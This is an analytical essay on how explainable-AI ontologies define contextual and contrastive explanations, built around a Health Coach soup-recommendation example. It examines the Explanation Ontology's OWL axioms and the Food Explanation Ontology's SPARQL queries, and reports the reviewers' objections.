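A contextual explanation refers to information other than the system's explicit inputs and output, so we need to know what those inputs are to tell whether an answer is contextual. Suppose Health Coach has a field for the season. Then "squash is in season" refers to an explicit input and is not a contextual explanation. If the developers remove the field, the same sentence about the same soup may become one. Because the definition excludes only explicit inputs, context can also include inputs that nobody entered, such as a location the phone detected. Much of what Dey calls context would fall into this group.

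The user, the situation and the broader environment are examples of context, and they overlap with the system's inputs. A personalised recommender works largely from information about the user. If UserA typed a broccoli allergy into a profile that Health Coach reads, the allergy is both information about the user and an explicit input. The rule excluding inputs has to take priority, or nearly every personalised answer would count as contextual.

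The clause **"that affected the computation"** makes the definition causal. Something can affect a computation without being one of its explicit inputs. For example, the season might determine which recipes are in the catalogue that month, or the people whose choices were used to train the model may have eaten more squash in autumn. If the season did not affect the output in some such way, it does not satisfy the clause, even if it is relevant to dinner.

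Later work by the same group moves away from this wording. In the released Explanation Ontology, Chari and colleagues describe contextual knowledge as related to, but distinct from, the information an AI task uses to make its recommendation. This is consistent with "affected the computation" only if the effect is indirect. Yet in an example from their article on the ontology, they label a patient's high blood sugar as contextual knowledge and also make it an input to the task that compares two drugs.

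Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, drop the causal clause and use Dey's definition of an entity instead. Their model estimates the risk that someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease. They take context from authoritative sources "not already considered by prediction models", mainly the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. The model uses only past diagnoses, age group and sex, so a guideline on which drug to prefer cannot have affected the risk score, but it can help a doctor decide what to do about the score. They provide such context for the patient, the predicted risk, and the list of features that contributed most to that risk. Chari's doctoral thesis (2024), *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations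 of AI Systems*, includes both definitions, the causal one in the chapter on the ontology and the newer one in the chapter on diabetes.

Padhiar and colleagues instead describe contextual explanations as giving the "external factors" that affect a decision, where "external" means not directly about food. Their ontology marks each class as internal or external with a true-or-false flag. Ingredients and diets are internal, while season, budget and location are external. By this rule, the season is context even if Health Coach has a field for it.

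| Definition | What context lies outside | Must it have affected the output? | Is UserA's broccoli allergy context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chari and colleagues (2020) | The explicit inputs and output | Yes | Only if it affected the output without being an explicit input |
| Padhiar and colleagues (2021) | The subject of food and health | Yes in the wording, but the method does not check | No |
| Chari and colleagues (2023) | What the model already considered | No | Only if the model did not use it |

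### Three things called context

Some of this confusion comes from using one word for three things: the setting that determines what someone is asking, the circumstances of the event or the user, and background knowledge from elsewhere.

Van Fraassen is mainly concerned with the setting of a question. For him, a context is an occasion with a time, a place, a speaker and someone addressed, and it settles what a sentence expresses. When someone holding a basket of apples says "Which one do you want?", the question is about the apples. With why-questions, the context also settles the foils. A person who says "Why this soup?" while reading a menu probably has the other dishes in mind, whereas someone who isn't hungry may want to know why they should eat at all. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes that spelling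 out what was implicit, such as an unstated contrast class, can sometimes remove this dependence on context. The triple that names the broccoli soup as the question's secondary parameter makes the contrast between the two soups explicit.

Circumstances are particular facts, such as that it is autumn or that UserA is allergic to broccoli. Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2015), in *An Ontology Design Pattern to Define Explanations*, include them in every explanation, using the form "X happened because of Y in some context C". In one of their examples, people search online for the actor Daniel Radcliffe mostly at certain times, which anyone familiar with Harry Potter can connect to the release of new films. Their program, Dedalo, looks for such connections in public data on the web, but it can also suggest the Under-20 Football World Cup as an explanation, because more than one tournament coincided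 with a film. If every explanation needs a context in this sense, having one cannot distinguish one type of explanation from another.

Background knowledge, such as the diabetes guidelines or the web data that Dedalo searches, is general and does not depend on who is asking. Van Fraassen separates it from the setting of the question. The setting determines what someone is asking, and one then judges the answers using the scientific theories accepted at the time.

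The answer "squash is in season" combines a circumstance (it is now autumn) with background knowledge (squash is available in autumn). A system needs both to give this answer.

The word "contextual" has other meanings in the names of two machine-learning methods. Contextual importance and utility measures how much an input feature matters given the current values of the others. Contextual explanation networks use part of a case's input to build a simple model for that case.

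### A cause of the output, or a reason to accept it

Suppose it is autumn and Health Coach recommends the squash soup. The season may have caused the recommendation, so that in spring, with everything else the same, Health Coach would have recommended another dish. Or Health Coach might have recommended the soup in any month, and the season only supports the recommendation because squash is likely to be fresher and cheaper in autumn. The 2020 definition covers only the first case.

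The two cases suit different questions. A doctor who asks what prompted a system to make a suggestion at that moment wants to know the cause. Padhiar and colleagues instead consider the question "Why should I eat Cauliflower Potato Curry?" and answer that cauliflower is in season. This is a reason to eat the curry whether or not the season influenced the recommender. It also fits their stated aim of giving users justifications for following the system's suggestions.

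They still use causal wording, saying that external factors affect the decision. But a post-hoc method like theirs cannot establish that the season affected Health Coach's decision. A more charitable reading is that "the decision" means the user's decision about what to eat, which the season can affect.

Someone with access to the recommender could test whether the season was a cause by running it again with a different season and everything else unchanged. If it no longer proposes the soup, the season was a cause. If it still does, the result is harder to interpret, because the season may have been one of several factors that were each enough to produce the recommendation. The test also has to change the season everywhere it enters the system. If the season acts through the recipe catalogue, changing only the date will have no effect.

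An answer that presents a support as a cause can mislead people about what the system will do next. UserA might read "because squash is in season" and expect Health Coach to stop proposing squash in spring. The allergy case is more serious. A user who is told that the squash soup is better "because you are allergic to broccoli" could reasonably conclude that Health Coach checks dishes for allergens. If the allergy is recorded only in the ontology, the next suggestion might contain broccoli.

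Supports have the advantage that they can be independent of the model. A doctor can use a guideline that played no part in a risk score to question what the score seems to imply, whereas a cause only shows how the model arrived at the score. But supports are also easy to find. A program that looks for any match between a dish and the current season or region will find one for a great many dishes, so a match may be little reason to recommend a particular dish.

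The simplest repair is to drop the causal clause and define a contextual explanation as an answer that draws on the user, the situation or the wider environment, beyond the system's explicit inputs and output. The answer should then make clear whether that information caused the output or only supports it. "Squash is in season, which is a good reason to have the soup" is accurate whether or not the season influenced the recommendation, but "The recommender chose the soup partly because squash is in season" requires the season to have been a cause. The Explanation Ontology already has relations called "supports" and "opposes" that could help record the difference.

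### One answer can be both, one or neither

Contrast depends on the form of the question, which sets a fact against a foil, while context depends on where the answer's information comes from, so an explanation can have either without the other. The soup example shows this if we assume that Health Coach's only explicit inputs are the user's search terms and a profile that lists allergies.

| Question | Answer | Contrastive? | Contextual? |
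|---|---|---|---|
| Why this soup rather than that one? | Squash is in season and broccoli is not. | Yes | Yes |
| Why this soup rather than that one? | Your profile lists a broccoli allergy, and the other soup contains broccoli. | Yes | No |
| Why should I eat this soup? | Squash is in season. | No | Yes |
| Why did I get this soup? | You searched for squash recipes. | No | No |

In their answer for the two soups, Padhiar and colleagues say that the squash soup is in season and that the user is allergic to the other one. This mixes the first two rows. By their own rule, the season is external and the allergy is not, so the answer as a whole is contrastive but only partly contextual.

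If every why-question is contrastive, as Gijsbers holds, the third column should be "yes" in all four rows. The useful distinction would then be whether the asker has a particular alternative in mind.

An answer that is both contrastive and contextual also needs context about the dish that was not recommended. The season explains the choice between the soups only if broccoli is out of season, and a system that gathers context only for the dishes it recommends will not have the data to check this.

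### Why taxonomies list them side by side

In the Explanation Ontology, contextual and contrastive explanations are both subclasses of a general class of explanations. Chari and colleagues keep the types separate because they serve different purposes, suit different situations and need different information. The list of types is meant for system designers, who can look up what each one needs. A contrastive explanation needs a second possible recommendation and the facts that would have led to it, while a contextual explanation needs information that the description of the situation does not contain.

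The group also used these types to describe what clinicians wanted. In a study of how diabetes specialists would use a prototype, they found that everyday and contextual explanations were needed more than half the time. Contrastive explanations were useful in a different part of the work, when clinicians were comparing options. Chari's thesis describes work by Teze and colleagues, who also distinguished the two, writing separate templates for seven types of explanation.

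The types of explanation overlap. In their 2020 survey, Chari and colleagues say that the explanations users receive include components of several types, and they call for "hybrid explanations". Padhiar and colleagues justify testing only contextual, contrastive and counterfactual explanations because these also contain scientific evidence, everyday evidence and traces of the system's steps. The drug example in the Explanation Ontology article combines contrastive and contextual explanation. It answers the question "Why Drug B over Drug A?", and the reason against Drug A is the patient's high blood sugar, which Chari and colleagues label as contextual knowledge.

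This overlap does little harm when someone is planning a system. It need not be a problem in OWL either, because two subclasses of the same class can share members unless an axiom rules it out, so a reasoner can put one answer in both. It becomes a problem when a person or a program has to choose a single type. Chari's thesis also presents MetaExplainer, a system whose first stage identifies the type of explanation that best addresses a user's question. This can work for contrastive explanations, because phrases like "rather than" and "over" usually signal them. The need for a contextual explanation is harder to identify from the wording. An answer to "Why should I eat this soup?" could cite the season or the user's search terms, depending on what information is available.

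An alternative is to treat context as a component of explanations rather than a type of explanation, as Tiddi and colleagues do. An ontology from TU Delft also does this, defining an explanation as conveying the causes, context, consequences and reasons of a phenomenon. A designer could then record each answer's foil (if any), the source of each piece of information, and whether that piece caused the output or only supports it. For the answer about the two soups, the foil is the broccoli soup and the season comes from outside the inputs. Someone would have to test Health Coach to find out whether the season was a cause.

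## Encoding the two types as classes in an ontology

In 2015, Tiddi and colleagues published an ontology design pattern that represents context as a component of an explanation. A design pattern is a small piece of ontology that other people can build into their own. The Explanation Ontology reuses parts of this pattern, but defines contextual explanation as a type with its own membership conditions, alongside contrastive explanation.

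### One pattern for every explanation

Tiddi and colleagues surveyed accounts of explanation in six disciplines, including philosophy, neuroscience and linguistics, and condensed them into four parts.

| Part | Role | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The earlier event, which does the explaining | Squash comes into season |
| P | The later event, which needs explaining | Health Coach proposes squash soup |
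| C | The situation in which both events happen | UserA is choosing dinner in autumn |
| T | The law or assumption that connects them | Food in season makes a good meal |

In the OWL version, every explanation must have at least one earlier event, one later event and one situation. Another axiom lets a reasoner infer that both events belong to that situation. Tiddi and colleagues consider the shared situation essential because without it an explanation could be a coincidence. But the reasoner uses the axiom to add the link, not to test for it. If someone pairs a squash harvest in October with a soup proposed in April in an explanation, the reasoner will put both in the same situation, unless some other axiom rules this out.

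They also used the pattern as a checklist for Dedalo's explanations of the Daniel Radcliffe searches. Dedalo found a context for the film releases (Radcliffe plays Harry Potter) but none for the football tournament. It could not supply the theory, which is roughly that people take an interest in actors when their films come out, so users had to add it themselves.

The pattern has no place for a foil, so an answer to "why this soup rather than that one?" would have to leave out the broccoli soup or force it into one of the four parts. Chari and colleagues criticise the pattern for other reasons. They point out that a case-based explanation has to refer to an earlier case, and that the pattern has no classes for the AI method that produced an explanation or the user who receives it. They kept the pattern's class `Explanation` and its relation `isBasedOn`, and built a larger ontology around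 them.

### The core classes

The later version of the Explanation Ontology, which Chari and colleagues published in a journal in 2024, extends the original nine explanation types to fifteen. The six additions come from a survey by Zhou and others and cover data, rationale, safety and performance, impact, fairness, and responsibility. This version has 1,707 classes, including those in the general scientific ontologies it imports. Chari and colleagues introduced 135 of them.

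| Class | What belongs to it | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account that suits the user's needs | "Squash is in season" |
| System Recommendation | An output of an AI system | The proposal of squash soup |
| Knowledge | Information available to the system or the user | That it is autumn |
| Object Record | Fields about one object that someone feeds to a program | The soup's entry in the recipe data |
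| Situation | The user's circumstances | UserA is choosing dinner |
| Question | What the user asks | "Why should I eat this soup?" |

An explanation addresses a question, and the relation `isBasedOn` links it to a recommendation and to knowledge. The knowledge can relate to a user, a situation or an object record. The recommendation comes from an AI task, such as deduction, which takes object records as input and uses an AI method.

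To use the ontology, a designer creates an individual for each explanation and links it to the things it draws on. A reasoner then uses each type's equivalent-class axiom to infer which types the explanation belongs to.

### The two axioms

Each axiom translates a few plain-English questions. For a contextual explanation, the questions are whether there are extra inputs that are not in the description of the situation, and whether including them would give better insights. For a contrastive explanation, they are which facts led to recommendation A, whether another recommendation B did or could have happened, what "foil" led to B, and whether A and B can be compared.

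Tetherless World's *Explanation Types*, a page of the ontology's documentation, gives the resulting axioms. Here they are with shorter names, and with two nearly identical branches of the first one merged:

```
ContextualExplanation is equivalent to:
  isBasedOn some (ContextualKnowledge and
      (inRelationTo some (Situation or ObjectRecord)))
  and
  isBasedOn some Recommendation

ContrastiveExplanation is equivalent to:
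  isBasedOn some (Recommendation and (used some Fact))
  and
  isBasedOn some (Recommendation and (used some Foil))
```

"Some" means "at least one", so `used some Fact` describes anything that has the relation `used` to at least one member of the class Fact. In the ontology file, Chari and colleagues define a Fact as an input or other consideration that led to a recommendation that occurred. The class Foil holds facts that would have led to a recommendation that could have occurred.

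### Classifying two soup explanations

Suppose a designer records two explanations. E1 is "Squash is in season". E2 is "Squash is in season, and you are allergic to broccoli".

| Triples for E1 | Triples for E2 |
|---|---|
| E1 isBasedOn SquashProposal | E2 isBasedOn SquashProposal |
| SquashProposal type Recommendation | SquashProposal type Recommendation |
| E1 isBasedOn Autumn | SquashProposal used SquashInSeason |
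| Autumn type ContextualKnowledge | SquashInSeason type Fact |
| Autumn inRelationTo ButternutSquashSoup | E2 isBasedOn BroccoliProposal |
| ButternutSquashSoup type ObjectRecord | BroccoliProposal type Recommendation |
| | BroccoliProposal used BroccoliAllergy |
| | BroccoliAllergy type Foil |

For E1, the reasoner proceeds as follows:

1. Autumn is contextual knowledge, and it relates to the soup, which is an object record.
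2. E1 is based on Autumn, so it meets the first condition for a contextual explanation.
3. E1 is based on SquashProposal, which is a recommendation, so it meets the second.
4. E1 is therefore a contextual explanation.

For E2:

1. SquashProposal is a recommendation that used a Fact.
2. BroccoliProposal is a recommendation that used a Foil.
3. E2 is based on both, so it is a contrastive explanation.

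The reasoner has added one label to each explanation, after someone chose the reasons and linked them. In their own food example, Chari and colleagues automate part of this work with another axiom, which makes a seasonal characteristic of a food an "environmental context" for that food. The designer then only has to link the explanation to the season. For the contrastive explanation, they extract the facts and foils before the reasoner runs.

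The axioms also do not check that an explanation is complete. In their 2020 example about two drugs, Chari and colleagues manually classified the explanation as contrastive. If they had forgotten to enter one of the recommendations, a reasoner would have inferred that an unnamed recommendation existed, because every member of the class must have one.

### What the contrastive axiom lets through

If we remove BroccoliProposal from E2 and let SquashProposal use both the season and the allergy, the reasoner still classifies E2 as contrastive, although the graph contains only one option. SquashProposal is now both a recommendation that used a Fact and a recommendation that used a Foil, and a single individual can satisfy both "some" conditions.

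Chari and colleagues' credit approval example appears to work this way. It explains a single credit decision to one customer, typing the factors that were enough for good credit as Facts and those that would have changed the result as Foils.

Using two recommendations would not guarantee a contrast either. An explanation would count as contrastive if it were based on both a soup recommendation that used a Fact and a loan decision that used a Foil, because no condition requires the two to answer the same question.

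In the drug example, the answer is that guidelines recommend Drug B, but the question's label in the ontology file has the two drugs swapped. The answer is therefore wrong for the question, but this doesn't affect the classification because the axiom doesn't mention the question.

### What the contextual axiom lets through, and what it misses

E1 would be a contextual explanation even if Health Coach had proposed the soup in July, because the axiom does not require the recommendation to have used the context. This conflicts with the written definition, in which context "affected the computation", but it suits explanations that cite the season only to support the recommendation.

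A more serious problem is that the context need not concern the dish. Suppose E1 is based on the proposal of squash soup and on the knowledge that strawberries are in season, and this knowledge relates to a strawberry tart. The tart is an object record, so the reasoner will classify E1 as a contextual explanation too, even though it gives the user no reason to eat the soup.

The second condition excludes almost nothing. Under a separate axiom, every explanation is based on some recommendation, so anything a designer has declared to be an explanation automatically meets the condition, even if the graph contains no recommendation.

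The axiom also does not cover some cases where the recommendation used the context. In the drug example, the finding that Drug A is not sufficient used contextual knowledge, the patient's high blood sugar. But the explanation is based directly only on the two recommendations, so the axiom does not classify it as contextual. The axiom for scientific explanations handles the same situation better, because it accepts scientific knowledge that either the explanation is directly based on or the recommendation used.

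In the manuscript they submitted for the later version, Chari and colleagues loosened the contextual axiom further so that more patterns would match. Contextual knowledge may also be an attribute of a situation or object record, or have an object record as an attribute, and the explanation may be based on an object record instead of a recommendation.

### What OWL can repair

An ontology could ensure that a contrast has two options by splitting recommendations into two disjoint classes, Chosen and Rejected, so that nothing can belong to both. A contrastive explanation would then need a Chosen recommendation that used a Fact and a Rejected recommendation that used a Foil.

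The drawback is that class membership holds across the whole graph, while being chosen or rejected depends on the question. If UserB got the broccoli soup, that proposal is what happened when UserB asks about it, but it is the comparison case when UserA asks "why did I get squash soup while UserB got broccoli soup?" With both questions in the graph, the same proposal would be both Chosen and Rejected, and the reasoner would report a contradiction. Making Fact and Foil disjoint causes the same problem. "Squash is in season" is a Fact when the system has proposed the squash soup, but a Foil under the ontology's definition when it has proposed the broccoli soup instead.

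Disjoint relations avoid this problem. An explanation could have one relation to the chosen option and another to the rejected option, and OWL allows the two relations to be declared disjoint, so that no explanation has both to the same thing. A proposal could still be chosen in one explanation and rejected in another. The food ontology's primary and secondary parameters already separate the two dishes in a question similarly.

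Other faults are harder to fix because the repair requires two parts of the condition to refer to the same thing. An OWL class expression describes links that branch out from one individual. It can require an explanation to be based on a piece of context and on a recommendation that used a piece of context, but in general it cannot require the two pieces to be the same. One exception is when the designer names the individual. A class can cover explanations that cite autumn and whose recommendation used autumn, but the designer would need another class for winter and for every other piece of context.

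A query has no such difficulty, because a variable must have the same value wherever it appears:

```
SELECT ?e
WHERE {
  ?e :isBasedOn ?r .
  ?r a :Recommendation .
  ?e :isBasedOn ?c .
  ?c a :ContextualKnowledge .
  ?r :used ?c }
```

Here `a` is SPARQL's shorthand for the relation `type`. The query finds explanations that cite the same context the recommendation used. To accept context that only supports a recommendation, one could replace the last pattern with two patterns that link the recommendation and the context to the same dish. This change would exclude the strawberries. A query for contrastive explanations could require two different recommendations that answer the same question. A rule can state the same conditions and then add the type to the graph.

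### What the class Foil holds

In E2, the class Foil contains the broccoli allergy, which follows Chari and colleagues' examples but not their definition. Under the definition, a Foil is something that would have led to the broccoli soup, such as the fact that UserA likes it. In the drug example, the Foil is the high blood sugar that counts against Drug A, and the "recommendation" that used it is the finding that Drug A is not sufficient. Tetherless World's *Exemplar Use Cases* describes a foil as "in support/against" a drug, which covers both readings.

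The ontology from TU Delft uses "fact" and "foil" as philosophers do. Van der Waa, Kaptein and Neerincx developed it for PAL, a system that helps people manage a chronic disease such as diabetes, and describe it in *Explanation*. In their example, a patient asks why the diagnosis was type 2 diabetes instead of stress. The diabetes diagnosis is the fact, and stress is the foil. The doctor's reasons for the diagnosis, low blood pressure and obesity, are separate from both.

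| Source | What a foil is | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Ontology, definition of the class Foil | A fact that would have led to the other option | UserA likes broccoli soup |
| Explanation Ontology, drug and food examples | A fact that counts against the other option | UserA is allergic to broccoli |
| Explanation Ontology, credit example | A factor that would have changed the output | A squash allergy, if the system checks for allergies |
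| PAL ontology | The option that did not happen | The broccoli soup |

The reasoner will accept any of the first three, because it uses only the fact that something belongs to the class Foil. The difference appears when a program turns the result into a sentence. A template that presents every Foil as a drawback of the other dish would produce advice that UserA should avoid the broccoli soup because they like it.

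The PAL ontology avoids this by keeping the rejected option apart from the reasons. It also defines a contrastive explanation more strictly, requiring the answer to address how the causes, context, consequences or reasons would have to differ for the foil to be true. But these definitions are in prose, so a reasoner can't apply them. The page still described the work as under development in April 2023.

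### Six use cases

Tetherless World lists the types the reasoner inferred in six use cases. The questions below come from the later article and Chari's thesis.

| Use case | Example question | Types inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Drug choice | Why Drug B and not Drug A? | Contrastive |
| Food | Why should I eat spiced cauliflower soup? Why creamed broccoli soup over tomato soup? | Contextual, contrastive |
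| Staff retention | What is the retention outcome for this employee? | Rationale |
| Health survey | Which patients, and which questionnaires, are most representative? | Case-based, contextual |
| Medical spending | What are the rules for predicting expenditure? | Data |
| Credit approval | Which factors contribute most to approval? | Data, case-based, contrastive |

The last four start from the output of IBM's AI Explainability 360, a toolkit of explanation methods. In the retention case, for example, a method learned rules from a few labelled employees and predicted rules for other employees. The designer recorded the rules as recommendations and linked an explanation to them, and the reasoner classified that explanation as a rationale explanation.

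The health survey shows how broad the contextual type can be. The explanation that names the most representative questionnaire counts as contextual because the axiom for environmental context covers a file in which a patient has taken part. But the questionnaires are also the data that the methods analysed, so they are hardly information from outside the inputs. Chari and colleagues concede that this classification is "less obvious".

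The use cases show that the axioms can produce inferences from data about food, medicine and finance. But the reasoner inferred only five of the fifteen types, and nobody tested whether it would wrongly accept an explanation, as it does with the single-option contrast and the out-of-place strawberries.

### Identical conditions on the documentation page

The documentation page gives the same axiom for everyday, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance explanations. It requires a recommendation along with the user's situation or experience. This requirement suits everyday explanations, but has nothing to do with bias or with who is responsible for a system. Counterfactual and data explanations share another axiom, which requires only a recommendation that used knowledge about an object record.

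If the ontology itself contained these axioms, every everyday explanation would also be a fairness explanation and a safety explanation, because classes with the same equivalent-class axiom have the same members.

The published results suggest that the error is only in the printed article. In the retention case, the reasoner inferred a rationale explanation, and Chari and colleagues report none of the five types printed with the same axiom. They also describe the rationale axiom differently, as looking for rationales or traces that support a recommendation. For medical spending, the reasoner inferred data explanations but no counterfactual ones, which the article attributes to the link between the recommendation and the dataset. The ontology file has a separate written definition for each type, though reasoners ignore such text. This evidence is indirect, since the tables might list only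 the types of interest. Comparing the class definitions in an ontology editor would settle the matter.

### Querying the axioms themselves

OWL stores axioms as triples too, so SPARQL can search the definitions as well as the data. Chari and colleagues use this for some of their competency questions, the questions the ontology must be able to answer. They wrote these for designers deciding which explanations to support. Tetherless World's *Example of Competency Questions* gives the queries.

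The simplest query finds the components of a scientific explanation by looking up the class with that label and returning its axiom, which includes a recommendation and knowledge from a study or scientific method. Another query searches the axiom of the trace-based explanation class for the AI models that can generate this type, and returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees.

A more ambitious question concerns a system that has ranked recommendations by comparing medications. Which type of explanation can it provide? The query looks for a type that meets two conditions:

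1. The type's equivalent-class axiom mentions a system recommendation.
2. A separate axiom links the type to abductive tasks, which reason from observations back to the conditions that would account for them.

The answer is contrastive explanation. This makes sense because a ranking supplies the rival options, but the query never refers to a ranking or to medications. It returns this answer only because the developers linked contrastive explanations to abductive tasks. The 2020 version of the question specified that the system was reasoning abductively. The later article omits this detail from the question, but the query still searches for it. A designer whose system ranks drugs by some other kind of reasoning might therefore get a different answer. In Chari and colleagues' own drug example, the task that produced the recommendations is deductive.

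These queries save designers from searching the documentation, but they can only return what the developers encoded. Someone who asked for the components of a contrastive explanation would learn that it needs a Fact and a Foil, but not that it needs a second option.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal *Semantic Web* publishes its peer reviews. All three reviewers of the manuscript by Chari and colleagues asked for minor revisions in the summer of 2022. One of them, who signed her review, was Ilaria Tiddi, first author of the explanation pattern.

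She asked which explanations would not be "user-centred", since explanation always involves someone who receives it. She also noticed that every scenario was about explaining a recommendation, and asked whether the ontology was meant only for systems that recommend things.

She asked where the division into types ends and how the authors decide this. She also wondered whether specific classes such as recipe, income or "clinical pearls" belonged in a general ontology. She said she was still confused about what an "object record" was, and she wanted to know which questions the ontology could not answer. Another reviewer found the evaluation method unclear.

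The published article addresses several of these points. It adds a section on motivation and a table of the ontology's size, and explains an object record using the example of a patient whose risk a system predicts. It calls the ontology "mid-level" rather than an "upper model", the term used in the manuscript. It also reports that the authors showed their competency questions to two system designers from their own lab, but this did not test them with outside users.

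How finely to divide explanations into types remains a largely open question. Chari and colleagues say they looked for explanations with different purposes, questions and components, but give no rule for when a difference justifies a new type. Their plain-English conditions for impact and fairness explanations show why such a rule would help. An impact explanation requires a recommendation with a statement of its consequences, and a fairness explanation requires the same plus a dataset. If both fairness conditions must hold, every fairness explanation is also an impact explanation. The article also does not list any questions that the ontology cannot answer.

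In December 2022, Tiddi and one other reviewer recommended accepting the revision by Chari and colleagues. The other reviewer doubted that the approach would reach working products, because editors for building these graphs, such as Protégé, are too slow and connect poorly with other software. The article acknowledges that reasoning is somewhat slow, but points out that it usually has to run only once, before users see any results. MetaExplainer, which builds on the ontology, supports five of the fifteen explanation types, including contrastive but not contextual explanation.

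## Queries that return a contextual or a contrastive answer

In the use cases of the Explanation Ontology, designers picked the reasons for an explanation and a reasoner then worked out its type. Padhiar and colleagues did the reverse with the Food Explanation Ontology. They started from a type of explanation and found the reasons with a SPARQL query written for that type.

### From a question to a sentence

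Getting from a user's question to an answer in English takes six steps.

| Step | Who or what does it | Result for the two soups |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the question into the graph | A person | `WhyThisSoupOverThat`, with a primary and a secondary parameter |
| 2. Describe the dishes, the user and the season | A person | Triples such as "Broccoli cheddar soup has broccoli as an ingredient" |
| 3. Derive what follows | The Pellet reasoner | Triples such as "Squash soup has autumn as a characteristic" |
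| 4. Export the ontology with the inferences | A person | One larger file of triples |
| 5. Run the query | A SPARQL engine | A row that contains Autumn and Broccoli |
| 6. Turn the row into a sentence | A person | "Squash soup is in season, and you are allergic to broccoli" |

Padhiar and colleagues wrote each sentence as a "possible answer" to go with the row. They say the ontology in its current form would suit a user with technical skills, and that they were building it into Health Coach for everyone else.

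### Sorting the characteristics

Most characteristics of a dish are no reason to eat it. A query therefore needs some way to tell the useful ones from the rest, and the ontology provides it by sorting characteristics into classes. The documentation from Tetherless World gives the axioms. Four of the classes matter for the soups:

| Class | Members | Broader class | In the soup case |
|---|---|---|---|
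| SeasonCharacteristic | Seasons in relation to some system | SystemCharacteristic | Autumn |
| LikedFoodCharacteristic | Foods that some user likes | PositiveUserCharacteristic | BroccoliCheddarSoup |
| AllergicFoodCharacteristic | Foods that are allergens for some user | NegativeFoodCharacteristic | Broccoli |
| DislikeFoodCharacteristic | Foods that some user dislikes | NegativeFoodCharacteristic | None |

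Autumn gets into its class only with the help of two more triples, both of which the release contains:

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | SystemA | type | System |
| 15 | Autumn | inRelationTo | SystemA |

The ontology also sorts relations into supporting and opposing ones, as Tetherless World explains on the project page. `hasIngredient`, `isAvailableIn` and `likes` are sub-properties of `isSupportedBy`, while `isAllergicTo`, `dislikes` and `forbids` are sub-properties of `isOpposedBy`. Both broader relations are transitive, and their inverses are `supports` and `opposes`. The squash soup contains squash, which is available in autumn, so the reasoner infers that Autumn supports the squash soup.

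By the same axioms, Broccoli supports the broccoli soup simply because it is an ingredient, so "supports" does not indicate whether the ingredient is good for the user.

### The contextual query, line by line

The example of a contextual explanation answers "Why should I eat Cauliflower Potato Curry?" Here is a condensed version of the query, with shorter names and numbered lines:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?c ?class
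WHERE {
  :WhyEatCurry :hasParameter ?dish .          # 1
  ?dish :hasCharacteristic ?c .               # 2
  ?c :isInternal false .                      # 3
  ?c a :SystemCharacteristic .                # 4
  ?c a ?class .                               # 5
  ?class rdfs:subClassOf :Characteristic .    # 6
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?class rdfs:subClassOf :Knowledge } }     # 7
```

Suppose the knowledge base says that cauliflower is available in autumn and potatoes in summer, and that it is now autumn.

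| Line | What it does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the dish in the question | The curry |
| 2 | Finds the characteristics of the dish at any depth | Cauliflower, Potato, Autumn, Summer |
| 3 | Keeps those with the flag for "external" | Autumn, Summer |
| 4 | Keeps those that describe the system's present situation | Autumn |
| 5 and 6 | Adds the kind of characteristic | Autumn, as a SeasonCharacteristic |
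| 7 | Removes labels such as Fact, which do not name a kind of characteristic | The same |

Line 4 excludes Summer because no triple relates that season to the system. The published result is a single row:

| characteristic | classes |
|---|---|
| Autumn | SeasonCharacteristic |

Strictly, lines 5 and 6 also match the broader class SystemCharacteristic, which would give a second row for the same season. The contrastive query prevents this with an extra filter.

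The answer that Padhiar and colleagues wrote for this row says that the curry uses cauliflower, which is available in the current season. But the row does not mention cauliflower. The reasoner links the curry directly to Autumn, and the query returns only the end of the chain. A simpler query keeps the ingredient:

```
SELECT ?ingredient ?season
WHERE {
  :CauliflowerPotatoCurry :hasIngredient ?ingredient .
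  ?ingredient :isAvailableIn ?season .
  :SystemA :isInSeason ?season }
```

This query needs no reasoner because all of its relations are in the original triples, but it finds only seasons. The original query would also return a location or any other system characteristic added later, with no new code.

Keeping the ingredient in the answer also shows how weak the reason can be. A dish with ten ingredients is connected to Autumn even if only one of them is in season. If that one is the cauliflower in a curry, "cauliflower is in season" is accurate, but "the curry is in season" is an overstatement.

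### A flag decides what counts as context

Line 3 depends on a true-or-false value that a person sets by hand. In the released ontology, anything with `isInternal` set to false belongs to the class ContextualKnowledge, but Tetherless World lists no value of the flag for any season. For the query to return Autumn, someone has to add it:

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Autumn | isInternal | false |

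If we change this value to true, the query returns an empty table. Nothing about Health Coach or the curry has changed.

To apply the definition from the previous sections, in which context lies outside the system's explicit inputs, someone would have to list those inputs in the graph. One line could then replace the flag:

```
FILTER NOT EXISTS { :HealthCoach :hasInput ?c }
```

This works only if the list of inputs is complete, and a person still has to write it. But developers can check the list against the recommender, whereas the recommender gives them no way to determine whether a season is "external".

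### The two-by-two table behind Fact and Foil

For contrastive explanations, Padhiar and colleagues added equivalent-class axioms to the classes Fact and Foil, which the Explanation Ontology had defined only in words. The axioms combine the two ways of sorting. Every member must be a characteristic of some parameter, meaning something that a question mentions, such as a dish. Beyond that, membership depends on this table:

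| | Supports a parameter | Opposes a parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Positive user characteristic or system characteristic | The class Fact | The class Foil |
| Negative food characteristic | The class Foil | Neither |

The reasoner puts Autumn in the class Fact as follows:

1. Autumn is a season in relation to SystemA, so it is a system characteristic.
2. The question has the squash soup as a parameter.
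3. Autumn is a characteristic of the squash soup, and supports it.

Broccoli goes into the class Foil because UserA is allergic to it, which makes it a negative food characteristic, and because it is in the broccoli soup.

The top-right cell is empty when the question is about two dishes. Something opposes a parameter only if the parameter dislikes it, forbids it or is allergic to it, and a dish can't be the subject of these relations. A diet can forbid foods, so the cell is useful for questions such as "What if I was vegan?", where the diet is the parameter. The only thing that can count against a dish is therefore a food in it that some user is allergic to, dislikes or forbids.

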